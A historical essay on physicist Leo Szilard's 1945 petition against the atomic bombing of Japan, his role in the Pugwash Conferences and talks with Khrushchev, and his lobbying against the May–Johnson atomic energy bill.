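# Leo Szilard, the Pugwash Conferences and Scientists' Activism

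## The 1945 petition against using the atomic bomb

Leo Szilard (1898–1964) was a Hungarian-born physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, helped start the American atomic bomb project, and spent his last nineteen years trying to limit nuclear weapons. In July 1945 he organised a secret petition against dropping the bomb on Japan. He later took part in the Pugwash Conferences, private meetings of scientists from East and West that began in 1957, and in 1962 he founded the Council for a Livable World, a lobby in Washington.

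Szilard took his doctorate in Berlin in 1922 and left Germany in 1933, weeks after Hitler came to power. That September, in London, he read that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed talk of atomic energy on an industrial scale as "moonshine". Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he realised while crossing a street that if some element split on absorbing one neutron and gave off two, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction. He patented the idea, kept the patent secret, and spent years looking for the element. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found it in December 1938, when they split uranium. By March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn, working at Columbia University, had confirmed that uranium releases about two neutrons for each one it absorbs, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. That July Szilard and his friend Eugene Wigner drove to Albert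 Einstein's summer house on Long Island, and Szilard drafted a letter, which Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt of a possible German bomb. Roosevelt received it on 11 October and set up a committee on uranium. The work grew into the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that General Leslie Groves ran for the Army.

From early 1942 Szilard worked at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) at the University of Chicago. He did not yet oppose using the bomb, and in January 1944 he urged Vannevar Bush, who had directed the uranium research before the Army took over, to speed up the work. The Department of Energy summarises his argument as being that the public would not grasp the bomb's power, or accept the sacrifices needed for peace, unless the bomb was used in the present war. Germany's collapse changed his view. He and his colleagues had built the bomb because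 they feared Germany would build one, and nobody expected Japan to do so. By the spring of 1945, he wrote, "it was not clear what we were working for."

### The memorandum and the meeting with Byrnes

In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt. He warned of an atomic arms race with Russia, suggested delaying the use of the bomb, and called for international controls and a cabinet-level committee that would hear the scientists. Einstein supplied a letter of introduction, though secrecy kept Szilard from telling him what his concerns were. Eleanor Roosevelt gave Szilard an appointment for 8 May, but the President died on 12 April.

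Szilard knew many people who could reach Roosevelt, but none who could reach Harry Truman. He reasoned that the Met Lab was so large that it must employ someone from Kansas City, Truman's political base, and within three days he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's appointments secretary read the memorandum and sent him to Spartanburg, South Carolina, to see James Byrnes, a private citizen who would soon become secretary of state. Szilard went in late May with the chemist Harold Urey and Walter Bartky, the Met Lab's associate director.

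The two men disagreed on almost every point. Szilard said that demonstrating the bomb would make Russia an atomic power sooner; Byrnes answered that General Groves had told him Russia had no uranium. Szilard thought it unwise even to test the bomb before the government had a postwar policy. Byrnes asked how Congress would fund atomic research if it saw nothing for the two billion dollars already spent, which Szilard later conceded was a strong point. Byrnes also thought that rattling the bomb would make Russia more manageable in Eastern Europe, an idea that left Szilard "completely flabbergasted". Byrnes reminded him that he came from Hungary and could hardly want the Russians to stay there. This account is Szilard's, dictated years later, but it fits what Byrnes did next. Byrnes sat on the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had formed to advise on the bomb. On 1 June,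 as Byers recounts in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (2002), the committee adopted Byrnes's recommendation to use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible.

### The Franck Report

Szilard's trip enraged the Army, and Groves summoned Bartky to tell him that Szilard had committed a grave breach of security. Szilard believed that Arthur Compton, the director of the Met Lab, set up a committee on the bomb's use to calm this uproar. *The Franck Report and Its Critics* instead traces the committee to 2 June, when Compton briefed his staff on the Interim Committee's work. The committee, made up of seven scientists including Szilard and led by the physicist James Franck, finished its report on 11 June.

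In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued almost entirely from American interest. They argued that secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most, because other countries knew the basic physics and Russia would find uranium. A bigger stockpile would not protect it either, since a rival who feared being outgunned would have more reason to strike first, and American industry was concentrated in a few crowded cities. That left international agreement, which depended on trust. A country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it on a city would struggle to persuade anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished. The committee therefore proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It did not rule out later use against Japan if the United Nations and the American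 public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

The report also argued that if international control was hopeless and an arms race was coming anyway, the United States should want the race to start late. It expected the race to begin "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration, so even a harmless demonstration might be a mistake. The committee guessed that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

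Franck carried the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, and it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. Compton attached a note objecting that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would save, and arguing that unless it was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of the next. The objection was unfair, because Franck and his colleagues had considered the American lives that might be saved and judged that other losses might outweigh them. Compton's second point was close to what Szilard himself had told Bush seventeen months earlier.

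The Interim Committee's Scientific Panel consisted of Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. On 16 June the four replied that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war, and that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." The Interim Committee agreed on 21 June. Army censors later inked out a sentence of the Franck Report so heavily that nobody could read it for decades. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, deciphered it from the original. The scientists had feared that early, unannounced use might make other nations see America "as a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein was not quite certain of the word "nascent".

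### Two versions of the petition

By July Szilard had given up hope of stopping the bomb, but he thought the scientists could still go on record against it, this time on moral grounds. He drafted a petition to the President, dated 3 July, and rewrote it two weeks later. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945) is the first version, and *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) is the second. Both texts follow.

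| Clause | 3 July | 17 July |
|---|---|---|
| Why scientists built the bomb | Fear of atomic attack during the war, a danger now "averted" | The same, with "the defeat of Germany" given as the reason it has passed |
| When an attack on Japan is unjustified | "In the present circumstances", and at least until Japan has heard public terms and had a chance to surrender | Unless Japan has heard public terms "in detail" and had a chance to surrender |
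| If Japan still refuses | The United States might have to re-examine its position | The nation might, "in certain circumstances", find itself forced to use the bomb |
| The bombing of cities | Atomic bombs are chiefly for "the ruthless annihilation of cities"; American raids on Japan already use methods that Americans condemned when Germany bombed England | No such passage |
| Precedent | The first nation to use the bomb may open "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale" | The same |
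| After the war | No such passage | Rival atomic powers would put every city in danger of "sudden annihilation"; America's lead brings an "obligation of restraint" |
| The request | No atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war" | No atomic bombs unless Japan knows the detailed terms and has refused them; the President then to decide in light of the moral responsibilities |

Szilard made the changes to win more signatures, after colleagues objected to his wording. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) overstates the original by describing it as a plea to avoid using the bomb "at all costs". The body of the 3 July text already made an exception if Japan had heard the surrender terms. Szilard's main concession was to add this exception to the closing request. He also removed the comparison with German bombing, which must have been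 hard to sign in wartime.

Neither version of the petition proposed a demonstration of the bomb. In a 1960 interview that Byers quotes, Szilard said he did not think a demonstration "was the real issue", because threatening violence to force an end to the war was in a sense as immoral as using it. He thought Japan wanted peace and that negotiation would have made the violence unnecessary.

In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, which accompanied the first version, Szilard (1945) explained why he was petitioning. He conceded that the President would probably decide on grounds of expediency, but wrote that such arguments could be made on both sides and needed a longer treatment than a petition allowed. The petition rested instead on "purely moral considerations". However small its chance of success, he thought it mattered that a large number of the scientists should state their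 opposition clearly. Many of his colleagues held that ordinary Germans shared the guilt for Germany's crimes because they had not protested, and did not accept the excuse that protest would have been useless. Szilard pointed out that Germans who protested had risked life and liberty, while Manhattan Project scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors. He added that because the American public did not know the bomb existed, only those who had worked on it could take a stand.

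Szilard had long thought this way. In his *Reminiscences* he says he foresaw Hitler's rise because the Germans he knew always asked what good their opposition would do, and kept quiet when they decided it would do little. He was now asking his colleagues not to reason that way. The petition, though, argues more from consequences than the letter does. It warns about precedent, and a passage he added on 17 July condenses the Franck Report's argument into two sentences, saying that a country which had broken its obligation of restraint would find it harder to bring the bomb under control.

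### Who signed, and who would not

The first version drew 59 signatures at the Met Lab. Szilard remembered about 53, including the leading physicists and many leading biologists but almost no chemists. Nineteen people on the signature list for the second version have job titles in chemistry, so the softer wording seems to have attracted more chemists. The total rose by only eleven, which suggests that some people who signed the first version did not sign the second.

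Sources disagree about how many people signed the petition. The website Atomic Archive heads its copy of Szilard (1945), *A Petition to the President of the United States*, with the number 68, but the sheets in the National Archives, transcribed by the researcher Gene Dannen, have 70 names, including Szilard's. Howard Gest, who had been a chemist at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, explains in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that the figure of 68 comes from a different copy, which the government returned to Szilard in 1957. Gest went through the archive file decades after the war and found that at least 67 people at Oak Ridge had signed their own petition, which asked for a demonstration before unrestricted use, and 18 more had signed another dated 13 July. In all, about 150 people signed one version or another.

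Scientists declined to sign for different reasons. Only two of the seven members of Franck's committee, Szilard and J. J. Nickson, appear on the final list of signers. Franck himself and Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the committee's report, thought a petition would undercut the report. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller took the copy Szilard had sent him to Oppenheimer, who told him that scientists had no business meddling in political pressure of that kind and knew too little about it. Teller did not circulate the petition, and later said he was ashamed of having been talked out of it. Gest notes that the historian Martin Sherwin doubted this account because of evidence that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer all along. Around the end of May, Oppenheimer had told Szilard that the Russians would understand the bombing of Japan if America informed them beforehand, and Szilard had replied that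 they would "understand it only too well."

The Army stopped the signing at Oak Ridge, arguing that the petition revealed the existence of a usable bomb. Secrecy also limited who could sign, because most of the project's workers did not know what they were making.

A poll gives a better idea of what the Met Lab as a whole thought. Compton asked Farrington Daniels, a senior chemist there, to put five options to the scientific staff by secret ballot. About two-thirds of those eligible voted, and Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these figures:

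| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| No military use, but a public demonstration | 16 | 11% |
| No use in this war, and as much secrecy as possible | 3 | 2% |

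Daniels dated the poll to Thursday 18 July, but that day was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) places the poll before the first test of the bomb on 16 July, which would suggest Thursday 12 July.

Both sides claimed that the result supported them. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy in charge of Oak Ridge, added the first two rows and reported that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb in a military setting. Gest prefers to add the second and third rows, which gives 72 per cent for a demonstration and a pause. Which reading is right depends on what "a military demonstration in Japan" meant to the 69 people who chose it, and the ballot did not specify whether the target would have people in it. On either reading, few wanted the bomb used with no pause at all, and only 13 per cent wanted to withhold it from military use altogether. Szilard's first version of the petition was far from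 the prevailing opinion in his own laboratory.

### From Compton to a secret file

Szilard wanted the petition to go straight to the President. Colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and on 19 July he gave it to Compton in an envelope, asking that only the person who opened the President's mail open it. Compton passed the papers to Nichols, who sent them to Groves on 25 July. In an accompanying letter, Nichols recommended forwarding them to the President but added that, taken together, they generally supported the existing plans. Groves's office delivered them to Stimson's on 1 August, five days before the first bomb destroyed Hiroshima, and Stimson's assistant George Harrison put them in the secret file.

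Truman never saw the petition, and there is no sign that Stimson did. By Gest's own chronology, Stimson had been back from Europe since 30 July, so the common explanation that both men were away at the Potsdam conference is incomplete. Captain Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, gave fuller reasons in a memorandum for the files in May 1946. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had had their say through the Scientific Panel, and the President was out of the country, so forwarding the papers would serve "no useful purpose". Szilard seems to have blamed himself a little. In his short story "My Trial as a War Criminal", he offers the petition in his defence, and the prosecutor has it struck from the record because Szilard should have known better than to send it through Groves.

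After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition. Groves had it reclassified as secret, and an officer explained in a letter, also stamped "Secret", that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. Gest dates the declassification to September 1958. The stamp on the July cover letter cites a Defense Department directive of 27 September 1958 but is dated 3 November 1961, so some of the papers were evidently released later than others.

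Groves had distrusted Szilard for years. In October 1942 he drafted a letter to the Attorney General calling Szilard an "enemy alien" and proposing to intern him for the rest of the war, but Compton stopped this with a hasty telegram. In June 1943 security officers recommended ending the surveillance of Szilard, and Groves ordered them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results". On 4 July 1945, the date on Szilard's covering letter, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask what Szilard had discussed with him in 1943. Dannen (1995), in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, interprets this as a search for grounds to charge Szilard under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness" and that Szilard had mostly worried about an arms race.

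Groves never brought a charge against Szilard, but after the war his influence helped keep Szilard out of a job at the new Argonne National Laboratory. Two lists in the archive sort the other signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left the project. Dannen concludes that officials used the lists for retaliation, which is plausible but is an inference from the lists themselves.

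### Whether delivery would have mattered

*The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) describes historians' disagreement about how much Truman decided. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that he made "a real decision", choosing between different kinds of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption, inherited from Roosevelt's administration, that the bomb would and should be used. Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as one not to override existing plans.

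If Bernstein and Norris are right, one more document would have done very little. Alperovitz's view, that the aim was to gain the upper hand over the Soviet Union, leaves more room for persuasion, but perhaps not by this petition. Szilard had already argued against that aim in person with Byrnes and failed to persuade him.

Truman had also heard some of the petition's case from people he had more reason to listen to. Ralph Bard, the under-secretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, dissented from using the bomb without warning, and then told Truman at the White House that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. Truman later told his adviser Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and concluded that it would not be enough. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, which Japan did not accept. The declaration mentioned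 neither the atomic bomb nor the emperor's future, so a signer of the petition could fairly have objected that these were not terms "in detail", though Truman could as easily have replied that he had met the petition's condition.

Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, argues that the bombings might not have happened had the administration heeded the Franck Report. That may well be right, but it assumes that officials would have been persuaded, and those who read the scientists' arguments that summer mostly were not. Gest, who signed the petition at Oak Ridge and thought it lamentable that it never reached Truman, agrees with Bernstein that by 1945 the momentum toward using the bomb was too great. Szilard had not expected the petition to work either. If argument could have changed the outcome, it was probably before the Interim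 Committee's vote of 1 June, when Szilard made his case in Spartanburg.

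## Szilard at the Pugwash Conferences and in private talks with Soviet leaders

Byrnes blocked Szilard again soon after the war. Szilard reasoned that the Russian government needed its physicists as much as the American government needed its own, so both would have to listen to them. He proposed that American and Russian scientists meet and try to agree on how to control the bomb before their governments began to negotiate. William Benton, an assistant secretary of state, liked the idea, but Byrnes, by then secretary of state, vetoed it, and did so again when the chancellor of the University of Chicago took it to Truman. Szilard gave this account in an undated draft speech. The veto may have made little difference, because relations between Soviet and Western scientists hardly existed until Stalin died in 1953.

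### How Pugwash began

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell eventually initiated such a meeting. Alarmed by the hydrogen bomb, he drafted a statement warning of human extinction and calling on scientists to confer. Einstein signed it shortly before he died in April 1955, and Russell read it out in London that July as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, with eleven signatures. Szilard did not sign it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who did, tells the story in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001). Russell planned a conference in New Delhi for December 1956 but cancelled it because of the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. He then turned to Cyrus Eaton, an Ohio industrialist who had offered to pay for a meeting in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where he was born. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met there in July 1957. They thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement,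 but they agreed to set up a Continuing Committee to organise more conferences. Its members were Russell, Rotblat, the physicist Cecil Powell, Eugene Rabinowitch and the Soviet academician Dmitri Skobeltzyn.

Szilard attended the first Pugwash conference and most of the later ones, but he did not call the first meeting or sit on the committee, and Rotblat and Rabinowitch had already worked out the agenda. Crediting him as a founder, as people sometimes do, is therefore too generous. The best argument for it is that he had proposed much the same thing in 1945, and Rabinowitch, who had served with him on Franck's committee, may have taken something from that proposal. Rotblat, however, traces the plan to talks that he and Rabinowitch began after Stalin's death, and credits Russell with starting the movement.

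### The statement he would not sign

The Pugwash Conference (1957) ended with a public statement bearing twenty names, but not Szilard's. He explained why in a letter of 20 August, calling the statement "not very exciting" and saying that it advocated stopping bomb tests in a "somewhat misleading, even though very meek" way.

Szilard presumably had in mind the report of the committee on arms control, which suggested that a prompt suspension of tests "could be a good first step". Another committee had estimated that the previous six years of testing would cause about 100,000 extra cases of leukaemia and bone cancer over thirty years, roughly 1 per cent above the natural rate. Szilard did not explain in the letter what was misleading, but the following spring he wrote that a test ban would do little to reduce the danger of war once both sides had all the bombs they needed. He probably thought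 the statement was misleading because it presented a health measure as a step towards disarmament.

Another passage is much closer to Szilard's own thinking. According to the statement, the "greatest peril" was that two smaller nations might go to war and that America and Russia might then intervene on opposite sides and fight with atomic bombs. Szilard used similar words within three weeks of the conference, and nearly the same words in a memorandum the next April. Both texts are later than the statement, so he could have borrowed the wording as easily as supplied it.

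Early in the conference he had proposed a different kind of statement, listing the questions the scientists had discussed and explaining why they mattered. His examples included why Russia had rejected the first American plan for international control and whether the approaching atomic stalemate made war more or less likely. He thought finding the right questions could sometimes get people halfway to a solution.

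### A design for better meetings

Szilard still considered the meeting "a very important experiment", and on 22 July he finished a plan for improving on it. His main complaint was that the participants had spent most of their time preparing the public statement. He wanted about twenty scientists to meet every six months for ten days to two weeks. Some would have no government responsibilities and know no important secrets, so they could speculate as freely as they did about physics. Observers would sit in as well. Those with government connections might say little, but they could take clearer ideas home. The participants would agree beforehand on the sort of communiqué to issue, and it would not claim a consensus.

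Szilard sent the plan to about two dozen people, including Edward Teller, Senator Hubert Humphrey and Alexander Topchiev of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He suggested the columnist Walter Lippmann and the diplomat George Kennan as early observers. He thought the organisers might invite Khrushchev and Nixon to the fifth meeting if all went well.

Szilard argued for relying on scientists because a statesman has to persuade people as well as devise policies, so his listeners ask what a remark is for, while scientists talking among themselves need only ask whether it is true. This described the Western participants better than the Soviet ones. In 1960 Topchiev formally asked the Continuing Committee to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed this as propaganda. After the committee declined, Topchiev took Rotblat aside and thanked him warmly, so the request had not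 reflected his own wishes. Szilard knew about the problem, and wrote in a memorandum of April 1962 that Russians in a joint study would speak their minds "if instructed by their government to do so".

In London in December 1957, the Continuing Committee discussed the form of future meetings. Szilard attended, although he was not a member. Rotblat and Rabinowitch had described three types of meeting and polled a few American and British scientists about them.

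| Type | Size and purpose | Who wanted it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large, with resolutions addressed to the world | Few of those polled | Rare; nearly 10,000 people came to one in Vienna in 1958 |
| B | Smaller, for scientists to clarify their own thinking and study the social effects of science | About half of those polled, and Rabinowitch | Annual conferences |
| C | Smaller still, on immediate political problems, to influence governments | About half of those polled, and Szilard | Workshops, up to ten a year |

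After two days of heated debate, the committee decided to hold both B and C meetings, and it alternated between them for the next few years. Szilard therefore got a good part of what he wanted.

### Living with the bomb

In July 1957 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that it was too late to abolish atomic bombs, because neither side could be sure the other had not hidden some. In an appendix to his plan, Szilard did not accept this reason but suspected that there were better ones for the same conclusion. If both powers were going to keep their bombs, the immediate problem was how to live with them.

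This was a large change from his earlier views. By his own account, in 1945 he had wanted America to give up its bombs, offer Russia generous aid, insist on inspection, and go to war if Russia still refused to cooperate. At a meeting in Chicago that year, the economist Jacob Viner had predicted that international control would fail and that some kind of balance would return once Russia had the bomb too. Szilard later said Viner had probably shown more foresight than anyone else there.

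Szilard called the coming balance an atomic stalemate, in which America and Russia could each destroy the other no matter who struck first. It would be stable only if neither side could wipe out the other's power to retaliate. If one country learned to shoot down 99 per cent of jet bombers, for example, the balance would be upset until the other caught up. Long-range missiles were much harder to stop, so a stalemate based on them might be more stable. But one side might get missiles first, crews at scattered sites might fire without orders, and hidden missiles would make later disarmament harder to verify. He wanted the scientists to study these objections before they accepted the missiles as inevitable.

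Szilard spent years rewriting these ideas. In May 1958 Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told Szilard that he had condensed about 8,000 words of a long article to 5,000. The magazine published "How to live with the bomb and survive" in 1960. Szilard proposed in it that each country define the threats it considered permissible, and that any nuclear war be fought by destroying evacuated cities. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Leo Szilard: Giving peace a chance in the nuclear age* (1987), finds the scheme prescient about invulnerable missiles but far too mechanical, since it would work only if leaders did not panic, accidents did not happen and communications did not fail.

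Szilard's support for minimum deterrence has held up better. Others had proposed the idea before him, arguing that each side needed only enough protected weapons to make an attack suicidal. Szilard thought about 12 Soviet missiles could devastate the main American cities, and perhaps 40 American ones could destroy a comparable number of Soviet cities. At the time America had roughly four times as many intercontinental missiles as Russia, and he warned that building more would ruin the chance of an agreement. He meant minimum deterrence to be a stage toward disarmament.

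With forces that small, a few dozen hidden missiles would matter a great deal, so the plan depended on inspection. Szilard proposed an agreement that either country could leave at any time. Each would then want to prove that it was not cheating, so that the other would not leave. The President would tell Americans that they had a patriotic duty to report hidden bombs, and informers would receive a million dollars, free of income tax. Szilard had lived in Germany after the First World War, when the courts jailed people for reporting violations of the Versailles disarmament terms, and he wanted each country's laws to encourage informers instead. He admitted that he knew much less about conditions in Russia, where informing a foreign body about secret weapons would have taken much more courage.

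### The pledge of April 1958

The second Pugwash Conference met at Lac Beauport, near Quebec, in the spring of 1958. There Szilard took up a Soviet proposal to outlaw the use of atomic bombs, which for America and Russia amounted to a promise of no first use. The American government had rejected it. In places like Korea, American troops might face a larger army with shorter supply lines, and without atomic weapons they might lose. In *Memorandum*, Szilard (1958) argued that America would have been wiser to accept, but he did not expect it to give up a temporary advantage, so he looked for a more limited pledge.

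Under Szilard's plan, America and Russia would each declare that in any war they entered, they would not use atomic bombs, or let their allies use them, except on territory the enemy had invaded. Colonel Richard Leghorn, whose military knowledge Szilard respected, had reached the same idea independently.

Szilard used Korea to show how this would work. In his example, war breaks out, with America helping the South and Russia helping the North. The South Korean army retreats thirty miles or more from the boundary, which Szilard's draft puts at the 30th parallel, evidently meaning the 38th. If the North Korean army gathers in that strip to break through, America may use atomic bombs against it there, but it may not bomb airfields, supply centres or troops on the northern side. If the South invades the North, the North has the same right on its own soil. The rule depends only on whose army has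 crossed the line, so nobody has to decide who the aggressor is.

The rule would mean heavy losses for an invader, and neither country would need to sign a treaty. Szilard saw no valid objection to it, but there are several. The bombs would fall on the country that America was trying to defend. In his example, the fighting would come close to Seoul, the South Korean capital, which is only about thirty miles from the border. The memorandum itself warned that existing American plans for atomic war could leave a country in ruins and a large fraction of its civilians dead. His pledge would limit the damage to a smaller area, but the invaded country would suffer all of it.

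It also fails a test that Szilard had set the previous July, when he wrote that a rule of restraint must leave neither side an appreciable incentive to abandon it once fighting starts. An invading army under atomic attack would have a very strong incentive to break the pledge, which would forbid it to reply in kind. Its government could order a retreat, but might not choose to after losing several divisions. The rule also requires a border that both sides recognise. In the same memorandum Szilard imagined West German troops going to the aid of one side in an East German revolution. Whether that would be an invasion depended on whether Germany was one country or two, which the governments disagreed about.

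The most serious problem is that the pledge would still allow someone to drop the first bomb. In a 1957 draft that accompanies Bernstein's article, Szilard had argued that a local war fought with atomic weapons was "likely to trigger all-out atomic destruction". A no-first-use pledge would have addressed that danger better, and by 1961 he was urging America to adopt one unilaterally.

### Khrushchev and the "angels"

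Szilard had meanwhile begun writing to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier. In September 1959 he sent Khrushchev an advance copy of "How to live with the bomb", and the following summer he asked him to support small, informal meetings between Americans and Soviets. He also kept American politicians informed. In September 1960 he gave copies of the correspondence to William Foster, a vice-president of the chemical company Olin Mathieson and an adviser to Vice President Nixon, who was running for president. Foster told Nixon that such meetings could be useful if the organisers chose the Americans wisely.

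On 5 October 1960 Szilard left the New York hospital where he was having treatment for cancer to meet Khrushchev, who was in the city for the United Nations session. Khrushchev's staff had scheduled fifteen minutes, but the two men talked for two hours. Szilard gave Khrushchev a razor and promised to keep him in blades as long as there was no war. Khrushchev replied that in a war nobody would have time to shave. Szilard said that whoever won the American election would try to reach an understanding on the arms race, and Khrushchev said he believed this too. According to Bernstein, who relies on Szilard's notes, they also discussed Berlin, regional police forces, further private talks and a hotline between Washington and Moscow.

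Szilard asked to report to Nixon. The Office of the Vice President (1960) answered on 1 November that Nixon would want to see him after the election, which Nixon lost a week later. Szilard flew to Moscow that month for the sixth Pugwash Conference and stayed about a month after it ended, because he had found that he could get ideas across only in private conversation. Over tea, the general secretary of the Soviet Academy told him that disarmament would pay for housing in Moscow and for twenty African dams like the one at Aswan. By Szilard's own test, it is unclear whether to ask if this was true or why the general secretary said it. In an obituary in the *Pugwash Newsletter* (1964), Alex Rich wrote that Szilard met Khrushchev again in Moscow, but Bernstein describes only the New York meeting.

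During the Berlin crisis of 1961 Szilard offered to take Khrushchev a proposal under which East Germany would move its capital out of East Berlin and West Berlin would become a free city. The Kennedy administration was not interested. In 1962 he tried to arrange for American government consultants and junior officials to talk privately with their Soviet counterparts. He called this the "angels project" because he wanted the American participants to be on the side of the angels, meaning willing to give up temporary advantages to end the arms race.

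The plan depended on people whose employers could forbid them to take part. Foster, who now ran Kennedy's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, barred the agency's staff and advisers from joining, although he had recommended informal talks to Nixon two years earlier. Szilard kept trying until June 1963, and in August the Soviets withdrew. Bernstein does not give their reason, but they may have seen less need for an unofficial channel because the two governments had by then agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban through official negotiations.

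Another project, a joint study group of American and Soviet scholars, did better. The arms control researcher Donald Brennan had proposed it at the 1960 Moscow conference. Szilard was unenthusiastic at first, but in April 1962 he asked Foster at least not to block it. The group first met in Massachusetts in June 1964, nine days after Szilard died, with Henry Kissinger among the Americans. Szilard had already given up on his own efforts, writing in February that he would make "no further attempts to engage the Russians in 'private discussions'" on arms control.

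### Credit for the hotline

Szilard's claim to the hotline rests mainly on his discussion of it with Khrushchev in 1960. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) notes that somebody had already raised the idea, without success, as early as 1958. In September 1961 Kennedy presented the United Nations with a group of measures to reduce the risk of war, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts in *Hotline*, but a direct link did not seem urgent until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. When the Russians accepted Kennedy's proposal at the Geneva disarmament talks, Time reported that some messages between him and Khrushchev had taken as long as seven hours. The governments signed the agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. It was a teletype link because Kennedy feared that heated words over a telephone might lead to war.

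The journalist John Maddox credited the Geneva conference, writing in the *Pugwash Newsletter* that there was good reason to think the hotline agreement would not have come about without it. He did not mention Szilard in connection with the hotline, though he was writing for Szilard's colleagues in the same issue as Szilard's obituary. Szilard may have made Khrushchev more receptive, but nearly three years passed between their talk and the agreement, and the missile crisis explains the timing much better.

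### How much influence he had

Bernstein concludes that Szilard's private talks, writing, lobby and meeting with Khrushchev may have eased the Cold War a little. He finds that Szilard had minimal influence on the Kennedy administration. He also judges that Szilard's thinking on nuclear strategy was less influential than Bernard Brodie's or Thomas Schelling's, perhaps because Szilard worked so far from power. He doubts that a deeper analysis of the Cold War would have helped Szilard change policy.

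People who knew Szilard from the conferences judged him more kindly. Rich wrote that participants from every country listened to him carefully, and Rabinowitch called his proposals ingenious and stimulating even when they seemed unrealistic. Maddox thought the ideas discussed at Pugwash corresponded closely to those discussed at Geneva. In 1962 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a minimum deterrent as a stage toward disarmament, much as Szilard had wanted, though Maddox thought the Geneva negotiations had inspired his proposal.

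Rotblat says that the Soviet scientists who came to Pugwash had influence with their government, and he counts the partial test ban among the treaties the movement worked for. Szilard deserves little credit for the test ban. He refused to sign the 1957 statement because of what it said about testing, and in 1960 he and Eugene Wigner publicly criticised the effort to negotiate a ban.

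## Lobbying Congress and founding the Council for a Livable World

Szilard's first campaign in Congress went much better than his private diplomacy. In the autumn of 1945 Congress had to decide who would run atomic energy in peacetime. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored a bill that the Interim Committee had prepared, and on 3 October Truman urged Congress to pass it.

### The May–Johnson bill

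The May-Johnson bill proposed a commission that would own all fissionable material, plants, patents and technical information. A full-time administrator and a deputy would run it, and in some circumstances military officers could hold both posts. Anyone who broke its security rules risked a fine of up to $100,000 and a prison sentence. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gives the maximum sentence as five years, while Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* gives it as ten. Many scientists at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge had tolerated Army control during the war but saw no reason for it to continue.

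May allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October, and Groves and Vannevar Bush spoke for the bill. Szilard, Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Szilard and others went to Washington to meet members of Congress, and the scientists set up a federation there with a small office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a trade union federation, supported the scientists.

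May gave way and added a second day, 18 October. Szilard and Herbert Anderson, a Met Lab physicist, testified that such strict rules would keep young scientists out of the field. Szilard also gave the committee a petition from scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge. Its best argument was that the commission could avoid being held to account by using its security rules to hide the policies that outsiders wanted to criticise.

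The House committee, "flooded with scientists' protests" according to TIME's *The Atomic Age*, began rewriting the bill. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg held it up with a parliamentary manoeuvre. Truman withdrew his support after an adviser, John Snyder, criticised the bill for neglecting peaceful research. Senator Brien McMahon then chaired a new committee on atomic energy, with Condon as its scientific adviser. According to Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*, he introduced a substitute bill on 20 December, which Groves opposed. The substitute put five civilian commissioners in charge. Truman signed the final version on 1 August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army the following January.

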